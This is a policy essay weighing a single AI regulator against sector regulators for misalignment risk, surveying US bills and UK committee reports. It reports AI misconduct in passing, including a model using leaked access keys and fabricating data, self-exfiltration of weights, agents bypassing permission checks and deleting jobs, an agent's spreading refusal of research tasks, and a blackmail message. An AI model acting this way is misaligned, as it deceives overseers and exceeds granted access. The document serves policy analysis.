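# Who in government should be responsible for AI misalignment: one lead institution or many sector regulators

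## Misalignment, and what it means to be responsible for a risk

Misalignment is a failure in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The concern is mostly about general-purpose AI, models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude that can do many kinds of work. A few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable of these models, and banks, hospitals, power companies and government departments then build them into their own operations. Governments therefore have to decide which public body should be responsible for misalignment. One option is a lead institution, a single body with legal duties and powers over the risk. Another is to rely on sector regulators, which each oversee one field, such as medicines, banking or aviation. Either can work alongside a coordinating office, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which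 brings agencies together but usually cannot make rules or give them orders.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple laboratory case of misalignment. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had kept its skill but learned the wrong aim. Misalignment can also arise when people set a goal that is a poor stand-in for what they want. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers more accurate.

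The definition of misalignment depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, raises the same question ("Which humans? Whose objectives?") and notes that the interests of AI company leaders differ from those of American workers or of people in poorer countries. On the narrow definition, which counts only the developer's intentions, a model that does exactly what its developer wanted at the public's expense is not misaligned. It may still be a matter for a regulator, but for reasons other than misalignment.

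Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. If such a copy kept running where its developer could not reach it, the developer would have lost control of it.

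Lawmakers and researchers define loss of control very differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is far broader. Its definition, reproduced in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), covers any system that pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended, which would include the coin-seeking agent. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of such scenarios, so the definition would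 determine how much work the department had.

Stix and colleagues at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They set the upper limit of deviation at the economic threshold that US security agencies use to identify national-level events, and they warn that none of their boundaries is exact. A bank supervisor could plausibly handle a deviation alone, but is less likely to be able to handle an event that affects several sectors at once.

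Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with an AI system. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

The categories partly overlap. Someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. People can also lose control without misalignment. Stix and colleagues list "pure malfunctions" as a separate cause and expect some to occur even if researchers solved alignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that AI could cause enough disruption that people lose control without any AI system gaining it.

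### Why a case can be hard to classify at first

Someone harmed by an AI agent sees little beyond what the agent did. Chocron and colleagues explain that the victim holds records of requests, messages and source accounts, while the company that hosts the model holds logs of the session and the customer's account, and neither can connect the two alone. To the victim, a criminal's agent can look the same as a well-meaning customer's badly configured agent, or one that has strayed out of a developer's own test. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* described it as the work of "attackers". OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20.

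Knowing which system acted does not settle why it acted. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), two researchers at Georgetown University, coded the year's publicly documented incidents and rated the evidence for the actor and the cause separately. For most incidents, their confidence was high about the actor but medium or low about the cause. Their clearest example is Anthropic. In July the company attributed a set of incidents in its cyber tests mainly to the test software and its operation, partly because the models' written reasoning treated the setting as a simulation. By September it had decided that this reasoning was biased towards concluding that the setting was simulated. The company never doubted that its models had acted, but its explanation had moved from a contractor's faulty set-up towards the model itself, which would need a different fix.

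The reverse error is also possible. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which corrupted data in an agent's shared memory was mistaken for misalignment. An operator who makes that error may retrain the model when the remedy was to quarantine the memory.

How an incident is classified tends to decide who handles it. Misuse leads to police and security agencies, while misalignment leads back to the developer. A system that routes reports by category will send some early ones to the wrong office. Public opinion may not follow these categories. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the developer highly causal despite its distance from the harm, which lowered the share of causality they assigned to the human user but not to the AI.

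### Where in a model's life misalignment can show

A model goes through training, testing, internal use, release, and use within a sector. Misalignment has appeared at early stages as well as late ones, and it has affected outsiders before any product existed.

During training in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model had to find county earnings data. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, it tried disposable email addresses, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for leaked access keys and logged in with one. When that failed to produce the data, it supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. Other agents in training probed public data providers for security holes after ordinary retrieval failed, but none of the probes succeeded.

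Testing has produced some of the most serious cases. Anthropic's models reached real systems in four security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one exercise, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Government testing has produced cases too. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July, with internet access deliberately turned on and the developers' misuse filters turned off. The institute says these conditions do not reflect what the public can use.

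Internal use means a developer running its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it. At Anthropic, an employee's agent started other agents with outdated instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs, probably by accident. In a separate internal experiment, one agent declined a research task, and later agents that shared its notebook declined too. Staff took three days to notice because the usual measurements looked normal.

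After release, the public is directly exposed to a model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that sent a user a message threatening blackmail, which nobody had intended. When a company in a particular sector uses a model, it adds aims of its own. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty works, and it escalates to harassment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers offer their models through channels not specific to any sector, so one model can end up in many applications, some of them safety-critical.

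Misalignment often appears at a later stage than the one where it began. The coin-seeking agent learned the wrong aim in training but showed it only in a new setting. How much damage a wrong aim does then depends on the importance of the systems the model works with, the outside resources it can access, and the actions it is permitted to take. An energy company that connects a model to its grid controls makes those choices, whatever the developer did earlier. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether oversight belongs with the developer or the deployer.

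The record does not show which stage is the most dangerous. Developers themselves disclosed most of the cases that Lemieux and Abouzeid coded, and only one case concerns a deployed system. The two researchers say their data cannot show how common such behaviour is. The small number of known cases from hospitals or banks could mean that failures are rare there or that few people are looking for them.

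### Six duties

Being responsible for a risk can mean taking the blame for harm or working to prevent it. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish forward-looking responsibility for prevention from blame and from legal liability. A public body responsible for misalignment takes on the preventive work. Blame and liability for a particular failure may still fall on the company whose model failed.

Anderljung and colleagues identify three things that regulators of frontier AI need: a process for setting safety standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and ways to secure compliance. A regulator can gain visibility by testing models and inspecting companies, or by receiving reports from companies, victims and whistleblowers. Rule-making and the power to order a stop correspond to standards and compliance. Because a government has many agencies and must account for them, somebody also has to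 run the response when an incident involves several agencies, and somebody has to explain to the legislature what went right or wrong.

The table sets out how each arrangement could hold the six duties.

| Duty | One lead institution | Several sector regulators | A coordinating office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for the problem | Its staff test models and inspect developers, before and after release | Each examines the AI products and uses in its own field | It gathers what agencies already know and seldom has testers of its own |
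| Being told of incidents | Developers and victims report to one address | Firms report to the regulator of the field where the harm occurred | It hears from agencies, usually second-hand |
| Making rules | It writes one set of binding rules for developers | Each writes or adapts rules for its own field | It proposes common guidance |
| Ordering a stop | It can halt a training run, internal use or a release, if the law grants that power | Each can halt a product or a use within its field | It can ask an agency to act |
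| Running the response across agencies | It directs the work and calls on sector bodies for help | The regulator most affected takes the lead, or several act side by side | It convenes the agencies and divides tasks by agreement |
| Answering to the legislature | One head answers for the whole risk | Each head answers for one part | Its director answers for coordination, and the agencies answer for their decisions |

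These are typical forms, and a statute can mix them. A legislature could give one body the duties over model development and leave use to the sector regulators. It could also create a body with a duty to look for misalignment but no power to stop anything. That body would resemble a lead institution in the statute but work more like a coordinating office in a crisis.

### The dispute

Any of these arrangements can fail through coverage gaps, capture or mission drift. A coverage gap exists where a risk can arise and no public body has both the duty to look for it and the power to act on it. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or another organised interest, instead of the public. Mission drift occurs when a body shifts its effort from the purpose it was given to one that is easier, better funded or politically favoured.

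The wording of a remit can create a coverage gap. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice set up a task force on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its job is to guard the technology against manipulation by "bad actors at home or abroad". This covers misuse but not a model that becomes misaligned without a bad actor's involvement, which leaves a gap unless some other body has the duty and the power to deal with it. Regulatory capture can be just as hard to notice. ITWeb's opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that influence over which risks receive attention, and whose expertise counts, can shape regulation even if companies don't write the rules.

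Supporters of a lead institution argue that misalignment is a single problem that comes from how developers train models, and that one body needs to find it, stop it and be accountable for it. Supporters of sector regulators argue that harm happens in particular settings, that the regulators that know those settings already have staff and legal powers, and that a central office can cover the rest.

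Coverage depends on whether existing regulators have authority wherever misalignment can appear, including in a training run or a developer's internal use, where there may be no product or customer. If they do not, some institution needs new powers, although a legislature could give those to an existing body.

A coordinating office that cannot give orders may not be able to make separate agencies act together, or do so quickly enough. A lead institution would still have some of this problem, because it would need the bank supervisor's help when the failure is in a bank.

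Both arrangements are vulnerable to regulatory capture. With a single regulator, the industry would have only one body to influence, and a small group of frontier developers would be that body's main source of information. The industry would have to influence more bodies if there were many regulators, but some of them may have little expertise in AI and rely on the companies for it.

A body founded to deal with misalignment might drift from that mission over the years, because misuse, national security or promoting the industry could offer quicker results and more political support. A sector regulator would face similar pressure from the start, because misalignment would be added to everything else it already handles in its field.

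## The case for one lead institution

The case for a lead institution rests on five claims. Misalignment begins in training, before any sector is involved. A single model then carries it into many sectors at once. Few people can test for it. An order to stop must come quickly from someone with clear authority. And when many bodies share a duty, it is hard to hold any of them accountable for neglecting it. These claims do not all support the same kind of institution, and the proposals based on them would create quite different bodies.

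### From training to the stop order

A model acquires many of its aims while its developer trains it. The coin-seeking agent had the wrong aim before anyone moved the coin, and an OpenAI model went looking for leaked access keys during a training run that involved no bank or hospital. Most sector regulators gain authority later, when a firm in their field sells or uses a product. In a September 2026 press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of the British Parliament, said that UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at deployment. It said this leaves responsibility with users rather than designers, and that regulators can neither test a system before release nor block its release.

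A government body therefore needs authority over developers while they are still training their models. This seems the strongest of the five claims, but it doesn't settle which body should have that authority, since a legislature could extend an existing regulator's powers to training runs. The claim also doesn't cover every case. If a company gives an agent a badly chosen goal after release, inspecting the training run would not have revealed the problem.

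Suppose next that a released model sometimes invents figures it could not find, as that OpenAI model did with its nine county earnings values. A bank gets a false credit figure, a hospital a false test result and a power company a false meter reading. Three regulators each see one odd failure at one firm. None has enough cases to recognise a pattern, and none can repair the model, because only the developer can retrain it. A body that oversaw the developer could combine the three reports and require a single repair. But this argument works only if the failures have a common source. Deployers give their systems different instructions and permissions, so three similar reports may have three causes, and Lemieux and Abouzeid found that the cause of an incident is usually harder to establish than the actor.

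Testing for hidden aims takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. In Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (2021), the economist Anton Korinek pointed out that AI talent was very scarce and that private companies had the best computers, the most advanced systems and most of the researchers. Britain has at least 13 regulators with remits relating to AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. If each built its own team to test frontier models, they would compete with one another and with the AI companies for the same few people.

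Scarce resources are a good reason to have one laboratory, but that laboratory doesn't have to be a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making UK AISI an independent technical body without regulatory powers. AISI could then pass its findings to all 13 regulators. The regulators would still need staff who understood the findings, and at least one would need the legal power to act on a fault in the model itself.

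Speed matters most when a mistake is irreversible. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a House of Commons committee heard in 2026 that developers cannot reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely. An order that arrives a week after such a model is released may achieve nothing. Confusion over who is responsible also causes delay. In the four days before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, an official would have had little basis for choosing the right regulator, since the victim was a software host and the attackers seemed to be human. Supporters of a lead institution want one person who can order a halt without first settling which regulator is responsible.

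A single authority can also be slow, and if it hesitates, no second regulator can act in its place. Several bodies with the power to halt models would be more likely to stop a dangerous one, but also more likely to stop a safe one. Acting quickly depends most on having that power already written into law and staff who are monitoring models. Having one body helps mainly by avoiding disputes over jurisdiction.

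### Many hands

The fifth claim is called the "problem of many hands", a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent harms patients because of an aim it learned in training. The medicines regulator had checked the clinical evidence, and the privacy regulator had checked how the hospital handled records. A testing institute had noticed something odd and told the developer, but had no power to do more, and a coordinating office had held a meeting. All four did their jobs, so a legislature that questions them will hear four accurate accounts without learning who should have prevented the harm. Divided responsibility may also make such failures more likely, because an official who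 knows that nobody will trace a failure to her office has less reason to spend scarce staff on preventing it.

Thompson did not think that blaming the person at the top solved the problem, because that person may have had no part in the decision, and leaders can publicly "take responsibility" without facing consequences. He preferred to ask what each official had done and known. His argument therefore supports a lead institution less than its advocates might hope, at least on blame.

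The case for one lead institution is stronger on prevention. If a statute makes the institution's head responsible for misalignment before anything goes wrong, a later inquiry can judge that person's conduct against that duty. But the head also needs the power to inspect developers and halt models. Without those powers, the head would be a scapegoat, and the officials with real influence would be as hard to identify as before.

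### Doing everything, or answering for the result

Supporters of a lead institution may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that one body should carry out all six duties itself wherever misalignment appears, including inside a bank or a hospital. The weak claim is that one body should answer for the result but may leave much of the work to others. The bank supervisor would still examine banks, but the lead institution would have to know whether it had done so, and the head of the lead institution would have to explain a failure in a bank to the legislature.

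The argument from many hands supports only the weak claim. The arguments from training, shared models and speed go further and support a single overseer for developers, with its own power to stop a model. None of the five arguments shows that a new body should replace the bank supervisor inside a bank. In *AI & Human Rights* (2026), Sara Ludlam and two colleagues at the law firm Brabners object to the strong claim because a regulator covering every sector risks a one-size-fits-all approach and may not understand how differently hospitals and law firms use AI.

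The weak claim avoids that objection, but a body that answers for other people's work needs some way to make them do it, or to do it itself when they don't. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a central body for Britain, set up by statute with strong regulatory authority, that would bring the sector regulators together, make sure they had the resources they needed, and find and fill the gaps between them. Without that authority, the body could only coordinate the regulators, though its director would be more exposed to blame than the head of an ordinary coordinating office.

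### Korinek's AI Control Council

Korinek wrote before ChatGPT existed. His main example of an advanced system was the model that determined which posts people saw on Facebook and Instagram, and his evidence came from the Facebook Files, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen made public. He divided the problem of controlling AI into direct control, the technical problem of making a system do what its operator wants, and social control, the governance problem of making sure that what the operator wants is acceptable to everyone else.

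Facebook failed at both direct and social control. Mark Zuckerberg set out to promote COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, but the platform filled with misinformation, which was a failure of direct control. The company also knew from its own research that Instagram was associated with worse body-image problems among teenage girls, and did not adequately address them. Korinek treated cases like this as failures of social control, because the system was serving the company's aim of keeping users engaged. Failures of direct control correspond closely to misalignment on the narrow definition, which counts only the developer's intentions. Failures of social control include much of what that definition leaves out.

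He proposed a federal AI Control Council with different tools for the two problems. For direct control, the Council would support research that companies had too little incentive to fund. For social control, it would decide which systems to oversee based on their size, computing power and reach. It would require impact assessments, run its own audits and experiments, limit the risks it found and publish the lessons. The regulatory powers therefore apply to social control, which is further from misalignment. An audit could still uncover either kind of failure, but a legislature that copied the design closely might create a regulator better equipped to deal with harmful business aims than with models that ignore their operators.

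Korinek would leave existing agencies in charge of their own fields. If a self-driving car crashed, the road safety regulator would handle it and the Council would advise. The Council would step in when an effect fell in a new domain or cut across several. His example is a social network that shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to move the market, in a way that existing manipulation rules do not cover. The Council would investigate that alongside the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would also step in if a misaligned model failed in cars, banks and hospitals at the same time, provided someone noticed that the failures were connected.

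This is a modest version of the weak claim, since the Council would not be accountable for a failure in an established domain. Korinek opens his case with the worry that "humanity may lose control over its creations". He does not say who would appoint the Council's head.

### The American proposals

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a much stronger body in an undated brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models into an independent regulator outside the department. The brief uses the centre's original name, the AI Safety Institute. The President would nominate several commissioners with staggered terms and choose the chair, and the Senate would confirm the commissioners. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from regulated companies could pay for the regulator.

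The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) to train, and would have to submit plans for managing its risks and shutting it down. Cloud providers and data centres that could run more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. A data centre at that speed would take about three years to reach the training threshold, so operators would need a licence well before they could train a covered model quickly. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the product's purposes and sectors.

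Under ControlAI's proposal, sector regulators would keep their own approvals. ControlAI says the application licence would support them by stopping a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. However, the proposal depends on a single regulator having authority over developers. That regulator would set the standards and issue the licences, and an expert board attached to it could order the shutdown of a model or application. ControlAI writes of AI development running "out of human control" and would ban AI systems from escaping their environments, including authorised escapes that the regulator judged unsafe by design.

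ControlAI weakens this case in a footnote, which accepts that Congress might leave the institute in Commerce, move it to another department, or create a coordinating body like CFIUS, the interagency committee that reviews foreign investment. The last option would give up much of what the rest of the brief argues for, because a licensing system with shutdown orders would be hard to run from a committee of agencies. In the British version, ControlAI proposes an independent regulator under the science department.

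Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, called in September 2026 for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He also backed "kill switches" to shut down AI systems that behave dangerously, which reflects a concern about control even though he didn't use the phrase. Five commissioners run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose record both sides of this dispute cite, while one administrator runs the Federal Aviation Administration inside the Department of Transportation. The President nominates all of them and the Senate confirms them. Both agencies write rules, license and inspect, so a close copy of either would need the strong claim for developers, but Khanna's call is too brief to show which duties he would give the new agency.

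The furthest-reaching proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, defines this as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department was running and had written its rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial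 superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

This plan needs the strong claim more than any other plan does, since a ban on development depends on a body that can inspect training runs and stop them. Any delay in staffing the department would also prolong the pause. The sponsors describe their aim as stopping the building of "machines humans cannot control" in an announcement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. They do not say how the department's head would take office, but ordinarily the President nominates a cabinet secretary, the Senate confirms the choice, and the President can dismiss the secretary at any time.

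Under this design, the president would choose the person responsible for preventing an AI takeover, which could decide how the department worked. In September, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. *Bern notice*, an opinion column in Blaze Media, argues that a cabinet agency with power over which systems may proceed invites politicisation. ControlAI's staggered commissioners would offer some protection against both a dismissive president and politicisation. The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

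Hawley and Blumenthal ask for much less, but they are the most precise about loss of control. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", from breaking operators' rules to subverting shutdown mechanisms. It treats "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, as a separate kind of incident. The Secretary of Energy, a presidential nominee confirmed by the Senate, would run a programme to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

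The ban on release would apply only to developers that do not take part in the programme, so a developer that cooperated could legally release a model that schemed throughout the tests. The ban would not cover internal use, because "deploy" means giving access outside the developer's custody, although the duty to cooperate would still apply. The programme would recommend containment measures but could not impose them.

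The two senators leave the choice of institution for later. Their bill would give the Secretary 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any need for a new agency or a new office in an existing one. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The case for it therefore requires only the argument that a single expert body should do the testing, not the strong claim or the weak one. This limited scope may help it politically. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn contains a programme of the same name, and in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender, who also describes renewed support for a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act.

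### The British committees

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on September 14. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". According to a law firm summary on Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the regulator would be the central point of contact for concerns about AI. It would test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, block launches and order withdrawals. It would also issue binding codes, punish breaches and order remedies for individuals.

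On paper this is the strong claim in its widest form, since the regulator's remit would cover all sectors. But the committee also wants Parliament to put UK AISI on a statutory footing and to require developers of powerful models to submit new models to it for testing. Both bodies would then have a duty to look for misalignment, and if they failed to find it, a later inquiry would have to work out which of them was responsible. It is unclear from published summaries who would appoint the regulator's head.

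Misalignment is a small part of the committee's case, which concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Witnesses described models out of line with human values, and the report cites the July OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems can override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The committee would prohibit the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control. The need for a new body is less clear for the committee's other concerns. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the challenges AI poses in its field were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

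The government's reply was due by November 14, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments. On November 30, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair. Such a committee can settle disputes between ministers, but it isn't a regulator.

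A second parliamentary committee, the Commons business and trade committee, addressed misalignment more directly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18. The report lists weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with powers to pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment and suspend services. According to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions.

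The division is sensible, because elected officials should decide how much risk the public bears. But it also brings back part of the problem of many hands. If a permitted model did serious harm, the minister could have set the limit badly, the institute could have misjudged the model, or the regulator could have enforced the limit poorly. The arrangement fits the weak claim only if Parliament holds the minister answerable for all three failures.

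The table compares the duties in these proposals, except Khanna's. It draws on the texts of Korinek's and ControlAI's proposals and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and on published summaries of the others. A dash means the text or summary does not assign the duty.

| Proposal | Looking for the problem | Being told of incidents | Making rules | Ordering a stop | Running the response across agencies | Answering to the legislature |
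|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek's Council | Yes | Company reports on set measures | Yes | Can curtail risks | Only for new or cross-domain effects | – |
| ControlAI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Sanders and Casar | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Yes | Information on request | Recommends only | No | – | Yearly plan to Congress |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Yes, alongside UK AISI | Yes | Binding codes | Launch and withdrawal | – | – |
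| Commons business committee | Verification, with evidence from UK AISI | – | Ministers set limits | Yes, including training | – | Ministers |

The proposals give the most detail on looking for misalignment, making rules and stopping a model. They contain little on how to run a response that involves several agencies, which the Hugging Face intrusion would have required. Only Korinek addresses this, proposing that the Council work alongside whichever regulator already has the case. Even a new regulator with every power over developers would need the bank supervisor's cooperation if a model failed in a bank, and most of these plans give it no right to demand that help.

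## The case for existing sector regulators

A bank supervisor already has inspectors who know the banks and the legal power to give those banks orders. A new agency would spend years acquiring the same knowledge and powers. Supporters of sector regulators also think it is unwise to let one body make every decision about a fast-changing technology, because that body's mistakes would affect every sector at once.

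### Why the setting matters

The setting in which an AI system is used determines what it can reach, and can also change how well it behaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. With newer models and better oversight, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

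Claude's success in one office did not reliably predict its behavior in another. The losses stayed small because it controlled only a shop. These failures look more like gullibility than pursuit of the wrong goal, but the same reasoning applies to misalignment. An agent with access to a bank's payments could lose far more money, and a bank supervisor is more likely than an AI specialist to know which payments the bank could not reverse.

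Gardhouse and colleagues themselves have reservations about regulation by setting. They study the European Union's AI Act, which sorts most systems by intended use and divides enforcement between national authorities and a central AI Office. They argue that this approach assumes a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Agents that make plans and use outside tools undermine both assumptions and make it harder to decide which authority should step in. For example, a bank's agent that can send emails and install software may cause harm well outside banking. The case for regulating by setting is therefore strongest for agents with narrow permissions.

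### Britain's white paper

The UK government set out the fullest official version of this position in its March 2023 white paper (a statement of planned policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It listed five principles for existing regulators to interpret and apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. According to Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation*, the government ruled out a new central regulator, although it also complained that a "patchwork of legal regimes" was holding companies back. The shared principles were meant to make those regimes more consistent.

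The white paper also proposed central functions inside government. Officials there would coordinate the system by monitoring how it was working, assessing risks across the economy and looking for gaps between regulators' remits. A regulator might find misalignment in its own field, or the central officials might notice that it fell between fields. The officials could report such a gap, but someone else would have to fill it.

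In February 2024, the UK government responded to its consultation on the white paper. The ministerial foreword described the approach as robust enough to address "societal harms, misuse risks, and autonomy risks", the last of which is the closest to loss of control. The government also used the response to examine new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, so even the ministers who championed sector regulation treated these developers as a separate question.

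Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation* reports that regulators received £10 million to build their capabilities but were given no legal duty to apply the white paper's principles. The law firm doubted that regulators had the knowledge for the task. Split equally among the 13 regulators with AI remits, the money would come to about £770,000 each, which would not pay for many specialists in frontier models. Ministers also asked the regulators for their plans, and the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) records that the replies appeared on May 1.

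Parliament's response was favourable at first. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sectoral approach right in its May 2024 report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. In *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin interpreted the same report as a sign that the approach was unravelling. The firm also quotes the government's conditions for passing a law. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and ministers would need to have a targeted remedy, lack confidence that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

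These conditions are a useful test because supporters of the sector approach wrote them. The condition about voluntary commitments now looks nearly met. In November 2026, the Society for Computers & Law reported evidence to the Commons business committee that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI can see new models before release. Both points suggest that the sector regulators' existing powers don't extend to the companies that train the models, though neither shows that a single regulator should replace the others.

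### British policy in late 2026

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By October 2026, the government had not introduced that law, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). It had gained powers to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. *UK AI regulation*, by the law firm RPC, says the government apparently delayed its planned AI bill to stay in line with the more permissive United States. The government continues to ask regulators to write guidance for their own sectors, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*.

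After the summer's incidents, ministers looked for something narrower than a new AI law. In September they declined to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence but left room for targeted measures on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules that protect the computer systems of essential services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments were meant to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The National Cyber Security Centre, UK AISI and the digital department would jointly work out how to contain incidents caused by AI agents.

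Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the announcement for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also warned that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of those incidents, and not to the AI companies.

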